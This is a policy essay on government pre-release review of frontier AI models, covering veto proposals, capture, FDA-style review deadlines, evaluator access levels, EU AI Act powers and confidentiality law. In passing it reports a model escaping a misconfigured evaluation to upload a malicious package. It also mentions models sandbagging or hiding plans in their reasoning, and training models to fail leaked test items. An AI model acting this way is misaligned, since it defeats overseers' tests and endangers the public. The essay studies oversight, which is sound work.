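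Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* eight days later, which says there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Khan describes this as a regime in which the government can block or reverse deployments that fail their tests. The framework is more tentative than Khan's description. It offers lawmakers a set of options and suggests they could start with a lighter version.

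Under the main option, an agency would look for four kinds of violation:

- the developer has not published the required reports or evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

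The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary measures when danger is imminent. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk and confine it to the four violations. That would protect developers from a hostile administration, but a serious drawback is that the agency could not act directly if its own scientists found a danger that the developer and the outside evaluator had both missed. It would have to show that the evaluation itself was defective.

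The framework also has no general rule that a developer must get permission before each release, so it is weaker than drug approval, though much stronger than OpenAI's plan. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says this authority should exceed anything in current law or in the proposals then before Congress.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that every new frontier model be independently evaluated to decide whether it is safe to release, and that any model that fails be kept off the market. CAISI or licensed private auditors could make the decision. In support, Sexton says that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. For cars, this is true of emissions, which the EPA certifies before sale, but not of crash safety.

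Sexton denies wanting to give the government "a standing veto over which models reach the market", and argues that it already has one. The June export controls forced Claude Fable 5 offline without a systematic evaluation, after another company had reported a way past its safeguards. A rule that keeps failed models off the market is still a veto in the ordinary sense. Sexton would change how officials use it, requiring them to base decisions on evidence, explain them as far as possible, and make them temporary and reversible where they can.

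The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, opposes any requirement for approval. Castro wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* after a White House economic adviser had spoken of models being "proven safe" before release, and while the White House was still considering an order. His main objection is that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. He also argues that AI models resemble software or publications more than drugs, and that American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it in advance. New models appear every few months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He adds that foreign developers would continue regardless, and that anyone could download the models they published. Castro would give CAISI more money, keep its tests voluntary and put the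 effort into fixing insecure software.

The point about foreign models is hard to answer, because no American reviewer can refuse a release in another country. The comparison with speech is less convincing for an agent that can break into a computer network by itself. The episode with Claude Fable 5 also weakens the argument about politics, since it happened without any approval law. A statute could at least require reasons for decisions and let a court review them. An approval law could address speed with a time limit, but much would depend on what happens when the limit expires.

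### Where Congress stands

By the end of September 2026, neither chamber of Congress had voted on a bill that would give the government a veto over frontier models. The House had made the most progress on weaker measures. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the federal AI testing office into law. On 23 July Obernolte and members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size.

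Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton objects that neither the auditor nor the government would have to decide beforehand whether a model should be released. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

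Senators discussed giving the government stronger powers. Negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these. Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear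 whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

### Whether a veto invites capture

Opponents of a veto can use Laffont and Tirole's bargain model to argue that the public would be safer with a reviewer that can only advise. In this argument, a veto increases what a developer can lose from a bad finding, so the developer will spend more on influencing the reviewer, and more spending will buy more influence.

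A veto raises the stakes of a review, but even without one, a published warning can reduce a developer's sales and may count against it in court if harm follows. The stakes also depend on the kind of veto, because a developer loses far less from a refusal that ends as soon as it repairs a fault than from an indefinite one.

Developers with more at stake will probably spend more on influence, though they may not aim it at the reviewer. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could escape a bad finding if CAISI were too small to finish on time. The developer could therefore lobby against CAISI's budget without asking any tester to hide anything. Even a reviewer with no veto is thus open to corrosive capture, and it would be hard to tell whether its budget was cut because of lobbying or just to save money.

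Carpenter and Ezell argue that a veto may improve a company's behaviour because the company wants a good reputation with the regulator. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm depends on future approvals, and a good reputation makes those more likely and quicker. AI developers are in a similar position, because new models soon replace old ones.

A little arithmetic shows how far this reply goes. Let G be what a developer gains by misleading the reviewer about one model, p the chance that the reviewer finds out, n the number of later models it must submit, and L what the reviewer's distrust would cost it on each of them. Ignoring the fact that later losses weigh less than immediate gains, misleading the reviewer pays only if

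G > p × n × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that G is $100 million, p is one in five and L is $80 million. With eight models still to come, the expected loss from misleading the reviewer is $128 million, which is more than G, so honesty is more profitable. With only five to come, the expected loss falls to $80 million, and misleading the reviewer becomes more profitable.

If the reviewer can only advise and has no veto, the developer gains less by misleading it but also loses less from its distrust. If both figures fall to a quarter of their earlier values, to $25 million and $20 million, the answers stay the same. The prospect of future reviews can therefore cancel the effect of higher stakes, but it does not automatically reverse it. The most important factors are how likely the reviewer is to detect deception and how often the developer expects to return. A company at risk of failing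 might care little about how its sixth model will be reviewed.

The reply also covers only one way a developer may try to stay on good terms with its regulator, which is to test carefully and report honestly. The developer may also cultivate friendships with the regulator's staff and offer them jobs, which would bring back the problem of cultural capture.

Higher spending does not necessarily buy more influence, because a veto also draws attention from competitors, journalists and courts, who can examine a formal refusal or approval. An official who approves a model that later causes a disaster would also be held more responsible than one who only commented on it, so honest reporting is more valuable to that official. Drug approval offers some support for this, since the FDA has had a veto for decades and Moss and Carpenter found little credible evidence of strong capture in any field.

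A captured adviser can only criticise a company's rivals, but a captured reviewer with a veto can keep them off the market, as Stigler's theory would predict. This danger is a good reason to let developers appeal and to require equal treatment, both of which are among Anthropic's safeguards. By Moss and Carpenter's inequality, it is not enough by itself to rule out a veto.

### How deadlines change decisions

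A reviewer with unlimited time can block a product by doing nothing. Most regimes therefore set a review clock, a deadline for finishing the review. The best evidence on how these clocks affect decisions comes from drug review.

The FDA has worked to deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies for reviews in return for faster decisions. The agency aimed to decide within six months on drugs that promised a significant advance and within 12 months, later ten, on the rest. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compares the safety problems that later emerged in new drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those in drugs it approved at any other time.

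Approvals had bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved in those weeks did worse. Their odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for other drugs. If 2 per cent of other drugs were withdrawn, that would mean about 10 per cent of those approved just before a deadline were too. This estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the manufacturer would discontinue at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high.

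FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the journal, pointing to errors in the records of individual drugs and saying that the agency's own figures did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data, reran the analysis and maintained their main conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may contribute to these problems by cutting short the deliberation late in a review.

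The researchers could not assign drugs to deadlines at random. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them might be approved near a deadline, and they might cause more problems later however they were reviewed. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably no easier to review. Deadlines therefore do seem to increase later problems, though the estimate of how much is unreliable.

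Faster reviews also have benefits. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker access to drugs that followed the 1992 law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the years lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at about 56,000 at most. Nobody has produced comparable figures for AI, but a reviewer of AI models would face a similar trade-off, because delay keeps useful models from people who would use them to find software flaws or develop medicines.

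### When the reviewer misses the deadline

The FDA's deadlines affected its decisions even though a drug stays off the market when the agency misses one. Reviewers are probably under more pressure when a missed deadline releases the product. Some older regimes kept the product off the market after a missed deadline and others released it. The 1976 chemical law also allowed the deadline to be extended.

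| Regime or proposal | Time limit | If the reviewer does not finish |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1938 to 1962 | 60 days, extendable to 180 | The company may sell the drug |
| FDA since 1992 | Usually 6 or 10 months | The drug stays off the market |
| EPA, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company may make the chemical |
| EPA since 2016 | 90 days, extendable to 180 | The company must wait, but gets its fee back |
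| OpenAI's plan | For Congress to set | The developer may release the model |
| Khan's alternative | For Congress to set | The reviewer gets a limited extension |

Release by default protects a company from an idle or hostile reviewer. But it also lets products through unexamined when the reviewer is overloaded, and it rewards companies for keeping the reviewer short of staff. Reviewers may respond by finding ways to extend the deadline. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the FDA handled the application for the sedative thalidomide, which would have taken effect automatically after 60 days. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. A less determined official might have let the application take effect. Kelsey was still holding the drug back more than a year later, when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects. Congress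 ended automatic approval in 1962.

Refusal by default gives companies a reason to want a well-staffed reviewer, because they bear the losses from delay. But it also lets officials block a product without explaining why. The Government Accountability Office (2023), in *EPA Chemical Reviews*, reported that since 2016 the EPA had typically finished less than 10 per cent of its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days. For an AI model that rivals may overtake in a few months, a long enough wait would amount to a refusal.

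Khan recommends either funding CAISI well enough to finish its evaluations or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension works well when several models arrive at once, but it cannot make up for a permanent shortage of staff. If a reviewer can examine four models a month but receives six, a one-month deadline with automatic release means two models a month go out unexamined. Allowing a second month helps at first, because the reviewer can carry unfinished work forward. By the fourth month the backlog has used up the extra time, and two models a month again go out unexamined. If models must wait for review instead, 12 are in the queue after six months, and a new one waits three months.

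Time limits can also constrain the government. One of Anthropic's options would let an agency restrict a model immediately when catastrophe seemed imminent, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Officials could act quickly on a serious finding but could not hold a model back indefinitely on their own. The period would have to be long enough for a court to understand the evidence, some of which might be classified.

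## What the reviewer is given, and when

A reviewer can judge only what the developer lets it examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. More of one can partly make up for too little of another, but some hidden flaws are very hard to find without looking inside the model, even for a tester who has read all its documentation.

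### From customer access to the weights

At the shallowest level of access, testers use the finished product on the same terms as a customer. They can learn whether the safeguards stop a given request, and the developer exposes only what it is about to sell. But testers cannot tell what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards, and caps on the number of requests may leave them with too few results for reliable statistics.

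CAISI often receives a version with reduced safeguards, which gives a better idea of the worst case. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" model, which it never trained to refuse, or switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. Sharing this version is riskier for the developer, because a dishonest tester could use it in a real attack.

Even without safeguards, rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts on average. The chance that testers see no success in n attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 60 per cent for 50 attempts and doesn't fall below 5 per cent until n reaches 299.

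Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it can help testers tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or held back, and sometimes reveals dangerous plans behind a harmless answer. But the written reasoning may be incomplete, so finding nothing alarming in it is weak evidence of safety. Developers often hide the raw text from customers, partly because competitors could use it to train imitations of the model.

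Testers can learn more from signals inside the model. Log-probabilities show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word, so testers can estimate the chance of a dangerous answer with fewer attempts, without waiting for one to appear. Activations, the numbers passing through the network, may help them detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. But a skilled outsider can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, which developers treat as trade secrets.

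Fine-tuning means training the model further on the tester's own examples. It can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed, which matters most when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves. The testers then have sensitive material of their own, because their examples and tricks would help an attacker if they leaked.

With the weights, testers can do all of this on their own machines, and can also alter the model's internal states to see how its behaviour changes. But anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the whole product. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can do much of the same work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection to its servers, so the developer need not hand over the weights. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside testers who had tried the deepest methods on a model with unpublished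 weights.

Internal documents and interviews with staff can reveal things that testing the model cannot. With the documents, testers can compare the developer's results with their own and look for tests the company ran but did not mention. In interviews, engineers may share doubts about a test that they never wrote down. Without the documents, testers have to rely on the developer's assurances. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but that assurance helps only people who already trust OpenAI. Giving testers this access exposes the developer's training methods and the known weaknesses of its safeguards. A tester who works with several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

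### Three proposed levels

Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries with and without safeguards, visible reasoning, earlier versions from training | Outline of training data and internal tests, more detail on safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
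| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests and set up the model's tools | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to internal signals and to the filters themselves | Complete internal test reports, detailed make-up of training data | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

AL1 and AL2 both call for at least 20 business days, and AL3 for more. The 20-day figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that involves. The levels are an attempt to define it.

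In practice, access has often fallen short of even the lowest level. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had about a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. They think companies could already offer AL2 without serious security risks, using safeguards that auditors in other industries rely on, such as temporary accounts and records of who opened which file.

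The levels are useful terms for describing access, but the case for the higher ones is incomplete. Charnock and colleagues reviewed earlier research and ran no tests, so nobody knows how many more dangers testers would catch with AL3 access than with AL1. They also relied on public information, and some developers may have given testers more access than they announced.

### When older regulators start looking

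The FDA also has a 30-day window, but it comes near the beginning of a drug's development. Before a company first tries a new drug on people, it sends the agency its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial. It may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Over the following years, the agency receives safety reports and usually discusses the design of the main trials with the company, so it can ask for a different dose or more patients before the company spends the money. When the company applies for approval, it hands over the trial data, including the data on each patient.

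Aircraft manufacturers apply to the FAA years before they expect a certificate. The two sides settle which standards apply and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them, and FAA staff can then attend important tests. The FAA can therefore object to a part while it is still being designed. Federal law lets bank examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs at any time, without waiting for an application, and question its officers under oath.

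Chemical review comes closest of the older regimes to a last-minute check, because the EPA may first learn of a new substance 90 days before production.

Reviewing a frontier model in the last 30 days before release comes later in development than any of these. By then the developer has paid for the training, reserved computing power for customers and promised the model to its partners. Testers can still recommend another filter or a smaller release, but if the problem lies in the training data, fixing it could delay the launch by months.

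Late discovery also makes the reviewer's silence more valuable to the developer. In the earlier illustration of Laffont and Tirole's bargain, the reviewer could receive a favour worth 2 per cent of the developer's loss for staying silent, or $500,000 for being honest. The favour is worth more than the reward only if the finding would cost the developer more than $25 million. Suppose a fault would cost $10 million to fix during training but $100 million in the last month. Early access would keep the loss below that threshold, removing the incentive to buy silence as well as the danger from the fault.

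In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers notify the government before starting a large training run. They might later also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, similar to those nuclear operators make. Developers might eventually need regulators' approval for the release and, as Carpenter and Ezell also considered, for the run itself.

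Before a training run starts, a regulator could check the developer's security and testing plans, but could only guess at the model's abilities. Belfield would use computing power as a stand-in for risk, and he admits that his proposals would be much less effective if better algorithms made huge training runs less important.

Early access has drawbacks even once there is something to test. A model can change a good deal in its last few weeks, so the version testers examined may differ from the one customers get. Years of contact also give officials more time to adopt the company's point of view, which Kwak calls cultural capture. An early review therefore cannot replace a final one, and the officials who conduct the final review should probably include some who were not involved before.

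### Contract, order and statute

CAISI gets its access by contract, so it is entitled only to what a developer has agreed to give. The White House text of Executive Order 14409 refers to "access to covered frontier models" but doesn't mention reduced safeguards, fine-tuning, weights or internal documents, so under the order a developer could offer only the finished product. The unpublished framework may be more specific, but the developer could still decline.

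The European Union's AI Act makes access a legal duty. Under the Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model either to check that the developer is obeying the Act, when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. The office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access, giving its reasons and a deadline.

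The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to cover source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can demand access to everything the developer's own employees can use, which would bring its access to AL3. It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would record what the testers did.

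The range of risks is also wider than in the American order. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. When signatories assess these risks, they must count versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model.

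The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained in May that the delay would not directly affect these powers. The detailed rules on access followed on 10 August, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records.

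So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. The same newsletter describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament were still urging the Commission to move from information requests to evaluations.

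Article 92 also does not require an examination before each release. It is better suited to investigating a model that has already caused concern. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the law, and without early access it may not have any.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

The EU negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission took part in the talks, but access went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the AI Office.

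Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outdo people at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access to the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August. By 1 June, Anthropic had decided to let ENISA into Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

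The terms took another three months to negotiate. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported talks on how the European side would keep the model secure. The negotiators also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic may not have caused all of the delay, because American restrictions on the model lasted until 30 June. Techzine reports that even afterwards, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

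On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and the public already had the safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5. ENISA's tests could help Europe defend itself, but they came too late to influence the release. OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

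Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers had access to the model with its safeguards reduced. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, and according to Techzine's source, neither did the British institute.

Anthropic agreed in principle two months before the AI Office's powers began, so the law cannot have forced it to agree. The prospect of those powers may have helped, but the Commission has not said whether pressure made a difference.

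### Thirty days with one model

The American order allows at most 30 calendar days, which include 20 to 22 weekdays, just enough to meet the 20 business days in the EU code. The schedule below is invented and assumes that the developer gives the reviewer the full 30 days and a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

| Days | Work | What testers need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Set-up: connect the model to test tools, check its version, seal off the test network | Working access and engineers to answer questions |
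| 5–12 | Automated tests: practice break-ins, question sets, hijacking attempts | Enough computing power for thousands of attempts |
| 8–18 | Expert trials: hackers, biologists and chemists work with the model | Visible reasoning, internal test results |
| 19–25 | Fixes and retests | A corrected version, with an account of what changed |
| 26–30 | Report | Corrections of fact |

Test set-up cannot be rushed, because a poorly isolated test can cause the harm it is meant to study. In September, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations. The Next Web reported that one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

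The automated tests depend heavily on computing power. If each attempt at a practice break-in takes eight hours and testers can run 20 copies of the model at once, they can make 60 attempts a day. At that rate, the 299 attempts calculated above for a single task would take five days, and ten tasks would take 50. To finish ten tasks in the eight days available, testers would need to run about 125 copies at once. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides whether to provide that capacity.

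Experts may notice abilities that a script would miss. But Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, build their own tools for the model or repeat tests that failed. Specialists with 11 days will mostly reuse methods from earlier models, which work well for familiar dangers but badly for new ones.

If the developer responds to a finding by adding a filter, testers can check within a few days whether it stops the attacks they already know, but they have little time to look for a way around it. If the developer retrains the model instead, many of the earlier results may no longer apply, and a week is too short to repeat the tests.

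The report is finished on day 30, and the trusted partners can get the model the next day. A developer that wanted to act on a serious finding would have to change its plans within a day, unless the testers had warned it earlier.

A month of testing can show that a model is dangerous much more easily than it can show that the model is safe. One successful break-in shows that the model can break into a system, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers did not try the right approach. Some questions also take longer than a month to answer. To measure whether a model helps novices in a biology laboratory, researchers have to recruit two groups, give the model to one and follow both for weeks or months. A month of testing also cannot show how an agent behaves after long use inside a real company, or what people will do with it once they connect it to tools that do not exist yet.

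### How dependence becomes capture

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides what testers will see of its next model. It can reward friendly testers with earlier or deeper access and become less cooperative with harsh ones. Testers know this, and may soften a finding to protect their access for the next review, even if nobody has offered them a job or asked for a favour. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the developer intended the effect and achieved it repeatedly. That would be hard to prove, since busy engineers could also be the reason for slow access.

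Testers also depend on the developer's tools. When tests run on the developer's servers, the company sets the speed and may be able to record every question. It could then foresee a bad result before the testers report it, or train its next model to pass the same test. The developer also supplies most of the context. If a model does something strange and only its makers can explain why, testers will probably have to start from that explanation.

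CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, drew a similar lesson from the Mythos talks. It objected that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company, and argued that the AI Office should be able to evaluate cyberattack capabilities itself instead of relying on developers' attestations.

A right of access that the developer cannot withdraw after a bad report would help most. A legal duty to provide access, with a deadline and a fine for refusal, means that testers no longer depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. The EU's rule on employee-level access also helps, because testers who can use whatever the company's staff use don't need to know in advance what to ask for. Turning off the logs keeps the test questions secret and prevents the developer from preparing its reply while the tests are running.

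Testers also need a way to confirm that the public gets the model they examined. With access to the hosting system, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the released model's. Charnock and colleagues recommend continued access to the tested version after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests and the developer cannot report only its best runs. A government would depend even less on the developer if it had its own test equipment. The European Commission, ENISA and the EU's Joint Research Centre are building a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026 according to Techzine.

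These rights are of little use to an office too small to exercise them. The same documents that let a well-staffed reviewer rely less on the developer's account can overwhelm a small one, a problem Wagner calls information capture. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

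## What stays confidential

A reviewer with deep access learns much that the developer wants to keep from competitors and thieves, and some of it has to stay secret. But keeping the whole review confidential can hide that a finding was softened, so each part should be kept secret only if there is a specific reason for it.

### Five things a review can hide

A review produces or uses at least five kinds of information: the product's design, the test items, the threshold for passing, the results, and the decision with its reasons. Disclosure and secrecy harm different people in each case.

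A model's design includes its weights, its architecture, and the data and methods its developer used in training. If these leaked, a competitor could copy years of work, and a criminal with the weights could run the model without safeguards. Keeping them secret does the public little harm, as long as the reviewer can see what it needs.

Test items are the questions, practice networks and marking schemes that testers use. If an item leaks, it is no longer a fair test, because a developer can train on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model can solve 30 per cent of a set of 200 hacking tasks, and that the government treats any score above 25 per cent as dangerous. If 60 tasks leak and the developer trains the model to fail them, the model solves only 30 per cent of the other 140, or 42 tasks, and scores 21 per cent. It passes even though it is as dangerous as before on any new task.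 Keeping the items secret mainly hurts researchers, who cannot check whether the tasks measure what testers think they do. Testers can reduce that harm by publishing a few samples and the tasks they have retired, as exam boards do with old papers.

A developer that knows the threshold for review can aim just below it, and a foreign government might use it to learn which attacks American officials fear most. But if the threshold is secret, a small company cannot tell whether to plan for a review, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treated similar models alike.

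Detailed results can help attackers. A report that a model found a way into widely used industrial software is dangerous until someone repairs the software. Bad results also cost the developer sales, but for the public that is a reason to disclose them, since buyers would want to know. Hospitals, banks and other governments have to decide whether to use a model, and without the results they have little to rely on except the developer's claims.

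The decision and its reasons are the hardest parts of a review to justify keeping secret. Before launch, even news of a review may reveal a company's plans. After launch, officials could publish a page saying that they tested the model, found certain risks and advised certain changes, and this would reveal almost nothing to a rival. Without such a page, a tester who softens a finding is less likely to be caught, because nobody can compare the finding with how the model later behaves.

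### American law on submitted secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. An offender can lose their job and spend up to a year in prison. The Act applies to a CAISI tester just as it does to an FDA chemist. But Congress can authorise disclosure in another statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. Without such authority, a cautious official will not disclose the information.

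Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask for an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. For decades, most courts decided whether information was confidential by asking whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

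The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in through the food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

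AI developers can meet the new test easily. They already keep details of their models private, and their testing agreements include promises of confidentiality. Officials who want a developer's cooperation can therefore help make its material exempt by promising secrecy, even if disclosure would hurt no one. A 2016 amendment to FOIA provides some protection against this. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Judges have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4.

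Test results may be easier for the public to obtain than submitted documents, because Exemption 4 covers only information the government obtained from someone else. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use the exemption to hide details of its emergency loans, since the Fed had generated that information by making the loans. By the same reasoning, a model's score on a test CAISI designed and ran is CAISI's own information. A passage that revealed how the developer built the model would still be exempt.

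*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) deals with the Constitution, which obliges the government to pay for private property that it takes. Monsanto had sent the EPA health and safety data in order to sell pesticides, and objected when Congress let the agency disclose the data and use them to assess other companies' products. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether disclosure amounted to a taking depended on what the law promised at the time Monsanto submitted the data:

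- Before October 1972 the law promised no secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and disclosure took nothing.
- From then until the end of September 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data could be a taking.
- From October 1978 the law told companies in advance how the EPA might use and disclose their data. A company that applied anyway had accepted the terms.

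Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not block the disclosure. Congress can therefore probably make publication a condition of reviewing future models, provided it says so before developers submit anything. Publishing material that CAISI has already received under a promise of confidentiality would be riskier.

The "probably" is needed because the Court relied on an exchange in which Monsanto gave up its secrets for the right to sell a pesticide. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a similar benefit, because selling ordinary produce is not a special privilege. A developer could argue that releasing software is more like selling raisins than selling pesticides. The government's reply would be stronger for a model that can break into computer networks than for an ordinary chatbot.

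### What older regulators publish

The FDA has to publish its main review documents within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. These include analyses by its doctors and statisticians, and a summary of any disagreements among the reviewers and how the agency resolved them. The FDA blacks out trade secrets such as manufacturing methods. Outsiders can still learn that a superior overruled a statistician who doubted a trial, which can help them spot pressure on reviewers.

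For a long time the FDA treated its refusal letters as confidential and left companies to describe them. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of these letters with what the companies had announced. The companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and the releases covered only 14 per cent of the points the FDA had made. In seven letters the FDA reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters, most of them about products it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about products still off the market, and promised to release future letters promptly.

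Lurie's findings are relevant to proposals that leave publication to AI developers, because a company has a strong incentive to say little about its own bad results.

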